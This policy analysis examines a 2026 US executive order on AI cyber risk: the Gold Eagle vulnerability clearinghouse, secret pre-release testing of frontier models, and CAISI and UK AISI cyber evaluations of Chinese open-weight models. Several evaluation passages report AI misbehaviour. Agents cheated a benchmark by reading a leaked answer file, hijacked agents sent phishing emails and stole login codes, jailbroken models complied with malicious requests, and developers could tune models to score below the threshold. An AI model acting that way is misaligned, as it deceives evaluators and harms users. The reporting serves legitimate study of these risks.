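Clause 2(d) creates a clearinghouse, a central place for organizations to report software flaws and coordinate repairs. The White House (2026) named it Gold Eagle and said it was already receiving and ranking vulnerabilities. The announcement came 12 days after the deadline, on July 14. Since the clearinghouse was already operating by then, the Treasury may have formed it on time.

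Suppose a power company uses an AI model to scan its software and finds a flaw in an open-source program that thousands of other companies also use. The company could report the flaw to Gold Eagle, which would check that it is real and whether anyone else has reported it. If attackers could use the flaw to shut down power stations, Gold Eagle would put it ahead of less serious reports. It would then work with the volunteers who maintain the program to repair the flaw, and help distribute the repaired version to everyone who needs it. The clearinghouse is also meant to "deconflict" scanning, so that ten companies do not each spend money searching the same code.

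CyberScoop's *White House details 'Gold Eagle' clearinghouse for AI cyber threats* reports that the Treasury manages Gold Eagle. The Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University helped build the platform for receiving reports. Gold Eagle will also look for flaws itself, using private companies' most advanced models, including Mythos.

The choice of the Treasury puzzled people in the industry, since CISA and NIST have traditionally handled software vulnerabilities. One technology industry source asked Axios what expertise the Treasury had in this area. Frazier and Rozenshtein suggest that Bessent's large role in AI policy after Mythos may explain the choice. The Treasury knows the banks well, but flaws in hospital software or power stations are further from its usual work.

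Gold Eagle cannot require anyone to fix vulnerabilities. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) adds that the administration had not explained how it would protect sensitive data or integrate the project with CISA's existing programs. Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) reports that by August, outside experts considered the government's promises overblown but thought Gold Eagle could help organizations decide what to fix first.

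That expectation seems fair. In June, software makers had fixed only about 6% of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them, so a shortage of known flaws was not the main problem. Ranking flaws better would help maintainers spend their time well, but someone still has to write, test and install each fix. The White House's announcement did not include the number of flaws received or fixed, so outsiders could not judge its promise of unprecedented speed and scale.

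Legal risk also gives companies a reason not to report flaws to Gold Eagle. *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026) cites a cybersecurity lawyer's warning that reporting could expose a bank to regulators or lawsuits. A bank that reports a serious flaw in its own systems creates a record of when it knew about it. If the bank then takes two months to fix the flaw and criminals get in, that record could help the people who sue it.

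A store of unrepaired vulnerabilities is a valuable target for attackers. In July, the Congressional Research Service raised this concern about the sensitive data that the order would concentrate in federal systems. In November, a cyber incident hit the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, according to Federal News Network's *Treasury FinCEN systems latest to be hit by cyber incident* (2026). That network mainly collects banks' reports of suspicious transactions and is separate from Gold Eagle, but a bank deciding whether to send the Treasury a list of its weaknesses would have reason to ask about the incident. *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate* (Bracken, 2026) reports that members of the House Financial Services Committee questioned bank regulators on December 1 about the regulators' own defenses, after a breach of a Treasury system.

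### Section 3: early access to new models

Section 3 covers models that developers have not yet released. It gave the Treasury, the Defense Department (through the NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (through CISA) until August 1 to set up a system for testing these models. They had to consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the Commerce Department (through NIST). NIST therefore advises on the system but does not lead it, even though its center, CAISI, already tested unreleased models under agreements with their developers.

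Clause 3(a) calls for a classified benchmark, a set of tests that measures a model's hacking abilities. A model that passes a certain threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The order doesn't specify the threshold and leaves the determination to the director of the NSA. This could mean that the director sets the threshold, decides whether each model passes it, or both. The director must consult several officials, including the head of CISA, but is not required to consult NIST.

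A detailed public test could show attackers which abilities to look for, and developers could train their models to score below the threshold. But keeping the test secret also prevents outside researchers from checking whether it is any good. The agencies can share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so they decide when to do so.

Clause 3(b) describes a voluntary framework with three parts. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building counts as a covered model. It can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", under rules that protect the developer's secrets. Finally, it can work with the government to choose those partners, who get the model early to strengthen critical infrastructure.

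The Federal Register text counts the 30 days back from a model's release to trusted partners, although news reports, including WIRED's, often describe them as coming before its public release. A developer might give the government access on September 1, let banks and software makers use the model from October 1, and release it to the public in December. The order sets no minimum or maximum length for the partners' early access, although most of the repairs would happen then.

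Clause 3(c) bars reading section 3 as authority for a mandatory licensing or approval system for new models. The clause has less legal effect than the fight over it might suggest, because the order could not have created such a system without a statute, and the clause does not stop Congress from passing one. It also applies only to section 3, so it does not affect any powers the government has under other laws. Its main value to companies is political, because it is a public promise that officials will find awkward to break.

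The agencies have not published the framework they produced under section 3. Section 4, on prosecuting people who hack with AI, is separate from that framework.

### Too weak or too intrusive

In *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, Cameron (2026) called the order a fundamental change from the administration's hands-off approach. The Congressional Research Service saw more continuity because the government still relied on voluntary tests and existing powers. Both descriptions fit, since the White House had accepted that powerful models could threaten national security without accepting that developers should be required to address the threat.

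Critics who wanted the order to do more point out that any developer can decline to take part. The Congressional Research Service also notes that the definition of a covered model could be too narrow and that 30 days could be too short to find the risks. CAISI may also have too few staff. Frazier and Rozenshtein cite a recent three-month period in which companies released six models, and they question whether CAISI could review that many even with the original 90 days.

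Another weakness is that the order has no provision for repeat tests, so a test before a model's first release can miss abilities that the developer adds later. In UK tests, a newer version of Mythos, released under the same name, succeeded at The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, up from three. The order also offers no protection against a foreign developer that publishes an equally capable open-weight model without telling the US government.

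Opponents of the order worry that a company that takes part may release its model later than a competitor that does not. They also worry that the government could favor some companies when it helps to choose trusted partners, and that the secret benchmark makes such favoritism hard to detect. A voluntary system could also become a requirement in practice if customers or officials began to treat the government's review as a seal of approval.

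Frazier and Rozenshtein acknowledge these drawbacks but think the danger from advanced models justifies them. They argue that without an order, officials would still get access to models, but through private deals with no fixed rules. In their view, a serious attack would then push the White House into hasty and much harsher regulation. Bessent also defended the voluntary design the day after the signing, according to FedScoop.

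Critics who call the order too weak mostly cite its text. The argument that it goes too far relies mostly on predictions, but these deserve some weight because the government has other ways to press a company that refuses. It is a large customer, and it had already labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk over a contract dispute. By July, according to the Congressional Research Service, the administration had also required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber abilities. A developer deciding whether to join the voluntary framework would have to consider that history as well as the promise in clause 3(c).

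## The unpublished framework for testing frontier models before release

Several AI developers were already letting the government test unreleased models under agreements with CAISI when President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. The general terms of those agreements are public. The order added a second system of early access, in which the NSA has a leading role, but the White House has not published the second system's rules.

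### CAISI's testing agreements

Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first agreements in August 2024. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI followed in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Their agreements came four weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and four weeks before Trump signed the order.

Under the 2026 agreements, CAISI can test a model before and after its release, CIO Dive reports. The order provides only for testing before release, so the later tests fill a gap. CAISI cannot block a release, but its reviews could affect how and when companies release their models, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government*.

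The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, cites this testing as a reason the government does not need coercive powers. The agreements show that large developers will cooperate when doing so requires little sacrifice, but they are weaker evidence of what a developer would do if CAISI found a serious danger days before a planned launch.

Meta was not among the companies that signed in May. In June the White House publicly called on it to join, which puts pressure on the company even though joining is voluntary. Meta's representatives attended a meeting with officials about the new framework in August, but the White House announced no agreements afterward, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

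It is unclear how CAISI's tests fit with the new system. In May, spy agencies and the Commerce Department reportedly disagreed over who should evaluate models, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026). The order then put the NSA's director in charge of deciding which models to cover. After the signing, Senator Ted Budd asked in his office's *CAISI Letter* (2026) about reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its test findings.

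### What is known about the August framework

A White House official said on August 3 that the framework had been ready by the August 1 deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The official separately confirmed this to CBS News but gave no details of the contents (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). Neither outlet named the official, but the official spoke on the administration's behalf, so the statements are firmer evidence than leaks.

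The framework is not classified, unlike the tests and the threshold (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The White House official told Axios that the administration was still not obliged to "broadcast" it to everyone.

White House staff went through the framework with invited companies in meetings on August 4. Most of what the public knows about its contents comes from unnamed people briefed on those meetings, mainly through Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026).

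| Subject | The order and official statements | Unnamed sources |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Models whose cyber abilities pass a classified threshold | Closed models with "state-of-the-art" abilities and national security risks, with no clear definition of either |
| Open-weight models | No separate rule | Excluded, with no restrictions on models already released |
| Government access | Up to 30 days, under rules on security and confidentiality | High-security storage, limited staff access and detailed logs |
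| Stage of development | Before release to trusted partners | As close to public release as possible |
| Who reviews | The NSA's director decides which models are covered | Officials from several offices take part |
| Companies taking part | Talks with "many more" than Anthropic, OpenAI and Google; no list | Developers of less advanced models probably left out |
| Trusted partners | Developers and the government choose them together | Selection unclear, including whether foreign governments qualify |

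The reported definition of a covered model is narrower than the order's because it excludes every open-weight model. It is also broader because "national security risks" could include help with biological weapons as well as hacking. If the sources are right, officials may review closed models for dangers that the order's cyber benchmark was not designed to measure.

Accounts differ on what companies had seen before the meeting. Axios reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* cites people who said that these three companies and Meta had not yet seen the details. Both accounts could be true if the companies had commented on an early draft but not seen the final version.

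Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said publicly at a conference in August that the agency wanted access to "all the models" and was talking with leading developers, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). He did not say which companies were taking part. The access he described is much broader than the framework described by unnamed sources, which would cover only the most advanced closed models.

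The framework excludes open-weight models, which leaves a large gap. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy said the framework was "never going to be the right tool" for advanced Chinese open models such as Kimi K3. On August 5, The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) reported that the administration might extend the framework to these models. Yet Stan (2026) writes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. Those developers could later come under rules that their larger competitors had months to study.

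Secrecy may also reduce participation. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reports industry fears that companies that have not been briefed will stay out because they know too little about the framework's terms. Officials had told companies they would hold a public event to promote the framework later in August.

### Attempts to obtain the text

On August 7, Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that litigates over executive power, used the Freedom of Information Act to ask four agencies for the framework, the names of participants, the terms they had accepted and the legal authority for the program. The group's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) argued that the records would lose their value within weeks because new models were already going through the review.

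On September 1, the group sued the National Cyber Director's office, the White House science office, the Commerce Department and the Treasury, according to Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). The group did not sue the NSA, which decides whether a model is covered.

Two weeks later, the government released 132 pages with nearly everything blacked out. The AI critic Gary Marcus, who received a copy, learned little from it except that science adviser Michael Kratsios and US chief technology officer Ethan Klein had taken part in the discussions. Protect Democracy's lead lawyer told Marcus that she expected to agree soon on a schedule for releasing further records (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*).

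The framework's text was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and on October 13, when Adam Conner wrote about it in Lawfare. The White House does not appear to have released it by early December.

### One model's path to release

Developers and agencies do not appear to have published a submission date, a test result or a designation for any model released since August. The best-documented case is OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which went through an improvised review in June and July, before the framework existed.

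OpenAI showed the government its plans and the model's capabilities before the launch on June 26. The company did not say in its announcement how long officials had the information or whether they could use the model themselves.

**Testing.** Neither side has published the tests, if there were any, or named the agency responsible.

There is no public sign that officials designated GPT-5.6 a "covered frontier model". The classified benchmark was not due until August 1, so officials may have had no agreed threshold to apply.

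At the government's request, OpenAI first offered the model to a small group, and it said publicly that it had told the government who the members were. Chief executive Sam Altman reportedly told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to McNeal (2026), in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*. If that report is accurate, officials could reject customers as well as learn their names.

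Twelve days after the limited launch, on July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad release.

The delay was short, but the August framework could cause a longer one. The government's review can take 30 days, and the trusted partners' early access comes after that. Part of this wait may overlap with the developer's final tests, since officials reportedly want models that are nearly finished.

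### Whether the system amounts to licensing

Clause 3(c) of the order rules out reading section 3 as authority for a licensing system, in which a company needs the government's permission before it can sell a product. Adam Conner, who leads technology policy at the liberal Center for American Progress, argues in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that the administration has created a "de facto AI model licensing system" anyway. He lists basic questions that remain unanswered, such as which models the system covers and whether developers can share them with foreign governments.

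Conner made the full argument in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published in August. On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public lost access to them. Two weeks later, OpenAI accepted the government's request to limit GPT-5.6. Conner infers that OpenAI had noticed what happened to Anthropic. Officials then cleared GPT-5.6 for general release and wrote a framework that few people had access to. Conner concedes that no single step is a license, but argues that together the steps let the president decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it.

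OpenAI's statements partly support this. According to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI said it did not want this kind of access process to become "the long-term default", but accepted it as the best way to reach a wider release. On the day OpenAI limited GPT-5.6, Anthropic announced that the administration had approved a limited release of its strongest cybersecurity model, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). Within two weeks, officials had influenced who could use the newest models of two leading developers.

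Some of the harshest criticism comes from people who generally oppose regulation. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the system could be "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden's. *What Should Be Done* (2026), a commentary for the Foundation for American Innovation, had already described the order in June as an involuntary preapproval system. These critics and Conner want different laws, so their agreement on the facts is more persuasive than if it came from one political camp.

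*License to model* (2026), by the law firm HSF Kramer, notes that the administration insists the review is voluntary. This is formally correct, because the order doesn't penalize a developer that never submits a model, but a source told Axios that the framework depends on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces".

However, a company that declines to join the program can still have its model labeled, as Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, another think tank skeptical of regulation, pointed out in a post quoted by Breaking Defense (2026). The NSA would probably need a developer's help to test an unreleased model, but it could test a released one much as any customer would. Although the order attaches no duties to the label, customers or export officials might still treat a covered model differently.

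Conner's best evidence dates from June, before the framework existed, when officials used a binding power against one company and made a request to another that had good reason to comply. That was close to licensing for those two companies. Outsiders cannot tell whether the framework continued this practice or replaced it with something milder. The clearest test would be a case where a developer refused the review, released a powerful closed model and suffered no retaliation, but no such case is publicly known.

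Conner accepts that a president may need to stop a dangerous model temporarily, and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. He wants Congress to require disclosure and allow companies to challenge such decisions in court. As an example of possible abuse, he describes a president who secretly makes the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and refuses the Democratic National Committee the same status. There is no evidence that this has happened, but it would be hard to detect without public rules.

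### How much has to stay secret

The government has good reasons to keep the benchmark itself classified. A realistic test might use unpatched vulnerabilities or methods the NSA uses in its own operations, and publishing either would help attackers. Published questions can also end up in a model's training data. The model might then score well because it was trained on the answers, and officials would overestimate its ability to attack unfamiliar systems.

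Whether to keep the threshold secret is a harder question, because publishing it would show foreign governments what level of hacking ability worries the NSA, but secrecy leaves developers guessing. The law firm Ropes & Gray warns in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) that companies may not know in advance whether a model will qualify, and that the public will have no chance to comment on the criteria. For a company with a fixed launch date, a decision it couldn't predict could delay the launch by a month. Officials could reduce this problem by telling a developer privately, and early, how its model compares with the threshold.

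These arguments do not justify hiding the procedure. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, told The Daily Signal that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark but "no good reason to hide how the program works." The White House could publish how to apply, who handles a model, how long each step takes and how to contest a decision without revealing any test questions. If the framework changes with the technology, as defenders of the secrecy say it will, the White House could revise the published version, as NIST does with its drafts.

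### Outside assessors and published criteria

The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a science policy nonprofit, objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard for a covered model and decides whether a model meets it. Its *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) warns that no outside expert can catch mistakes. If the NSA tested a model with a poorly designed agent and concluded that the model was harmless, the same officials would approve the result. The Illinois experiments with teams of agents showed that this danger is realistic.

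FAS proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centers as outside assessors. These research organizations, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, work mainly for government sponsors. Their agreements restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Government agencies would still make the final decision, as they do when FedRAMP approves cloud services.

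FAS acknowledges that this would take time and money, but considers the cost manageable because the centers already have defense contracts, secure buildings and technical staff. Time could be the bigger problem, because if the NSA needed 20 of the 30 days and the assessor another 15, the review would run late unless someone cut the tests short. More people would also handle an unreleased model, which would increase the risk of theft.

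The assessors could avoid most of the delay by checking the benchmark before any new model arrives. They could run it on models already on sale, try better agents and report where the scores were misleading. A full second assessment would then be needed only when a model scored close to the threshold or the first results looked odd.

The centers would be more independent of the developers than of the government. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose them. FAS sees their existing relationships with the agencies as an advantage, and the Software Engineering Institute has already helped build the Gold Eagle platform. The centers could probably catch technical mistakes but might hesitate to challenge a decision an important sponsor wanted. Another FAS proposal, *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*, calls for a new center under the Commerce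 Department. That center would be further removed from the NSA, but the department would first have to set it up and hire its staff.

Developers have accepted outside checks in principle. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) describes how outside assessments can supplement a company's expertise and build confidence in its safety claims. But the Forum, an industry group, expects developers to decide when to bring in assessors and how much to involve them. Under the FAS proposal, the government would choose the assessors.

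FAS also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners after consulting the NSA and CISA. The criteria would depend on an organization's function, such as running a power grid or maintaining software that many hospitals use. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* describes partner status as possibly "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America". A company that gets a powerful model early can repair its own systems first and may gain a commercial advantage over competitors that have to wait.

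Publishing the criteria also has drawbacks. Attackers would learn which kinds of organization are likely to have access to unreleased models, and companies might exaggerate their importance to qualify. A small water utility could meet a test based on function but lack the staff to use the model or protect its access. NIST would therefore need to add security requirements, and small organizations might need help to meet them. The White House's growing influence over CAISI also puts NIST's independence in some doubt.

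The partner criteria would be the easier of the two proposals to adopt. NIST could write them without classified information, and they would not delay any model's review. They would not prevent favoritism by themselves, because officials could still choose among many qualified applicants. Requiring officials to give a written reason for each refusal would help. It would also let a rejected hospital network, for example, fix a security problem and reapply.

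## CAISI's published tests of Chinese models

The NSA's benchmark for new American models is classified, but CAISI has published several tests of open-weight Chinese models since September 2025. The reports describe in some detail how federal testers measure hacking ability. Together with British tests, they also indicate the delay between an American company building a powerful hacking model and attackers being able to download one that is about as good.

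### How a cyber evaluation works

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. It relies mainly on two sets of tasks. CTF-Archive contains 285 difficult capture-the-flag puzzles from a platform at Arizona State University. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, contains 41 real flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and tries to write the most powerful exploit it can. The patch reveals where the flaw is, so ExploitBench does not test whether a model can find new flaws.

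Neither set covers a whole intrusion, so testers also use cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to cross machine by machine. One such range, The Last Ones, requires a 32-step attack that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish.

CAISI ran every model with the same software for taking actions, the standard agent from Inspect, an open-source testing toolkit. Using one agent makes the comparison fairer, but the Illinois experiments showed that the same model can perform much better in a better-organized team of agents. The scores are therefore more useful for ranking models than for predicting what a determined attacker would achieve.

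Testers must also decide when to stop an agent. On ExploitBench, CAISI allowed 300 messages per task. On the puzzles, it set a limit of one million "weighted tokens" (a token is a short piece of text). Text the model writes counts in full, new text it reads counts at 23%, and all the text it reads, new or reread, counts at another 2%. For example, an agent that has written 500,000 tokens, read one million new tokens, and read 13.5 million tokens in total, including rereading, has used 500,000 + 230,000 + 270,000 weighted tokens. It has reached the limit and has to stop, even if it was about to succeed.

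ExploitBench awards a model up to 16 flags per flaw. The easiest flags are for reaching the faulty code and crashing the program, and the hardest is for arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. A model's score is the percentage of available flags it captures.

GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, with a standard error of 0.9 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 19.6% to 23.2%. The interval accounts for chance variation but not for differences in test setup. Two weeks later, CAISI reported a score of 24% for the same model on the same benchmark, slightly above the interval, and did not explain the change. Small differences between reports therefore deserve little weight.

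CAISI uses item response theory, a method from school testing, to compare models that took different tests. The method gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and estimates the chance of success as 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)). CAISI then rescales the abilities so that 400 points equal a tenfold difference in the odds of success. If one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points lower should solve it about 9% of the time. CAISI can then look for the earlier American model with the same ability and count the months between the two releases. The method treats a model's skill as a single number, which is a rough simplification for a model that solves puzzles well but writes poor exploits.

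Agents can also get a high score by cheating. CAISI discovered that agents had found the answer to one puzzle in a configuration file, where someone had left it by accident. Agents with internet access can also look for published solutions. Testers therefore have to check how a model reached an answer as well as whether the answer was right.

### The Kimi K3 assessment

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 through its own service on July 16, 2026, and promised to publish the model's parameters by July 27. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published their test results on July 23 in the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) and updated them in August. They ran only some of their usual tests because of how the model was hosted.

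| Test | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76.2% on average |
| Flaws with arbitrary code execution, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached in The Last Ones, out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |
| Complete attacks on The Last Ones, out of 10 | 1 | None reported | 6 and 7 for the two best |

The 76.2% average comes from *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026), and the zero for GLM-5.2 comes from The Decoder.

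Kimi K3's 32% is the share of flags it captured, not the share of targets it broke into. If all 16 flags were available for each of the 41 flaws, it captured about 210 of 656. The model did a good part of the work of building an exploit, but none of the flags it captured was for arbitrary code execution, the most dangerous kind of exploit.

Zero successes in 41 tasks is still statistically compatible with a true success rate of up to about 9%. All 41 flaws are in Chrome, which Google's engineers and outside researchers examine constantly. A small company's neglected web server would be an easier target, so a model that fails to take over Chrome may still do a lot of damage elsewhere.

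Results from The Last Ones, a cyber range, support this. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, and UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. Ten attempts are too few to estimate its success rate precisely, and the true rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. TechInformed also points out that the range deliberately included a path for the attacker.

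Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from writing exploits or attacking the simulated network. The testers had switched off the American models' outer safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests, to measure those models' full capabilities. They warned that the results were preliminary, and that Kimi K3's overall cyber rating was less certain than other models' because it came from ExploitBench alone.

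The assessment also does not name the leading American models in its ExploitBench comparison, a weakness missing from its list of limits. Their average score was 76.2%, while the best ExploitBench score in the GLM-5.2 report was 57.2%, for Mythos Preview. Readers cannot tell whether the increase comes from stronger models, a changed setup or both.

A private test had similar results. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that Kimi K3 recovered from failed approaches and kept track of long attacks much better than GLM-5.2, which had solved none of the same challenges. Kimi K3 made progress on a harder set but had no verified successes.

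### The earlier reports, from DeepSeek to GLM-5.2

CAISI's first report on Chinese models, in September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. CAISI found some of the largest gaps in cyber tasks. DeepSeek's V3.1 solved 40% of the Cybench puzzles, and OpenAI's GPT-5 solved about 74%.

The report also found that agents running DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, were on average 12 times as likely as agents running leading American models to follow malicious instructions. In a simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malicious software and gave away login details. The R1-0528 agents stole login codes in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for the American models, according to *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025). When testers used a common jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around refusals),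 R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

In December 2025, CAISI reported that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking also solved 40% of Cybench. On CVE-Bench, a test based on publicly known flaws, it scored about 51%, compared with 37% for DeepSeek's V3.1. However, OpenAI's open-weight model, gpt-oss, solved almost 50% of Cybench, more than either Chinese model. Part of the gap between Chinese and US models was therefore a gap between open and closed models.

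In May 2026, CAISI placed DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading American models across five subjects. On CTF-Archive, CAISI estimated the DeepSeek model's score at 32% from a sample of the puzzles, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 71%. The benchmarks DeepSeek chose had put its model only about two months behind.

GLM-5.2 scored 39% on the same puzzles in July, and CAISI rated its cyber abilities as similar to those of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. It was also much harder to hijack than the DeepSeek models of 2025. None of 31 publicly known attacks worked on it in the final test, but CAISI's automated attacker, which generated new attacks, succeeded against it sooner than against the closed American models.

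NIST's list of updates now includes an item on Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, which was released in August. Irregular tested the model and found that it completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model.

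### Trade rivalry and uneven comparisons

CAISI tests Chinese models partly because President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to, and the Commerce Department has used the results to promote American products. When the DeepSeek report came out, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it was clear that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted." The reports include American models only for comparison. A reader could reasonably suspect that an agency under Lutnick would choose tests that favor American models.

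CAISI's methods address much of this suspicion. CAISI says it chose the benchmarks for its DeepSeek V4 report before seeing the results and gave every model the same budget and agent software. It used DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced one of the company's own scores to check for mistakes. For GLM-5.2, CAISI used a special mathematics prompt from Z.ai, without which the model scored 5% to 10% lower.

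CAISI has also published findings that do little to help American sales. Although it reported in 2025 that a comparable American model cost 35% less to use than DeepSeek's best, it reported that by May 2026 DeepSeek V4 was cheaper than its nearest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks. The British institute, which does not answer to the Commerce Department, reached the same four-month estimate for GLM-5.2 on its own short hacking tasks.

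The complaint about uneven comparisons is stronger. CAISI measures American models' capabilities with their outer safeguards off and their safety with those safeguards on, but it ran GLM-5.2 without added filters in both cases. Each choice makes sense by itself, because filters would hide a model's real ability and a criminal running an open-weight model would not install any. Together, though, these choices make the American models look both very capable and very safe, and an ordinary customer cannot get both at once.

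Woodward and Rogoyski note that the Kimi K3 comparison is not with American models as companies normally offer them. A criminal has to choose between an American model that may refuse his requests or report him and a weaker Chinese model that he can alter as he likes. For him, the practical gap is smaller than the gap in scores and may not exist. The reports would be more convincing if CAISI named every comparison model and showed scores with and without safeguards side by side.

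### How far open-weight models trail

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) gives the best public estimate of the gap. The institute gave models five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks and ten attempts at The Last Ones. It estimated that open-weight models trail the frontier by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for those released between January and September 2025.

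| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model with similar results | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, five subjects | GPT-5 | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI, short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, cyber tests | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

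Open-weight models lag further on long attacks than on short tasks. AISI treats its cyber range results as weaker evidence because it has fewer ranges and can't always tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan.

Kimi K3 seems to have closed some of that gap. It averaged 17 steps on The Last Ones, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6 (February) and 22 for Mythos Preview (April). That would put it between three and five months behind on this one network. On ExploitBench it still scored below GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 trails by so much on exploits. This is plausible because American safeguards block many requests for working exploits, which leaves few examples for training a model on American models' outputs.

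Some security companies see a smaller gap. *Chinese AI is now on par with Anthropic in terms of cybersecurity* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) reports that GLM-5.2 beat Claude Opus 4.8 in some of Semgrep's tests, and that other researchers found it equal to Mythos in some bug-finding scenarios. These results are compatible with CAISI's because finding a flaw and turning it into a working exploit are different skills.

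The newest result, which the British institute published on December 8, concerns Kimi K3.1 Pro. Moonshot released the model in October and its parameters in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that it matched the Anthropic model, released in June, on three new ranges, and concluded that the gap had "broadly held." Kimi K3.1 Pro came out about four months after Claude Mythos 5 and became available for anyone to download about a month later.

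The new ranges also address part of the criticism of The Last Ones. One of them, Doing Life, simulates a small company that follows basic security advice, with antivirus software on every machine and weaker login methods disabled (Faisal, *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, 2026). Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack on this range in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two, a difference too small to be meaningful. Neither model finished the hardest range, Zero Energy (AIAIAI.FYI, *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5*, 2026).

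A lag of four to seven months is therefore a reasonable estimate for late 2026, with the recent results nearer four. Most of the narrowing happened before the summer. A steady lag offers little reassurance when the leading models improve quickly, because the models that anyone can download improve just as fast a few months later. The estimate is also based on when companies release or announce models, so it excludes any lead they hold internally. By December, for example, Anthropic had a more capable model than Mythos 5.

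### Cheaper models as attackers

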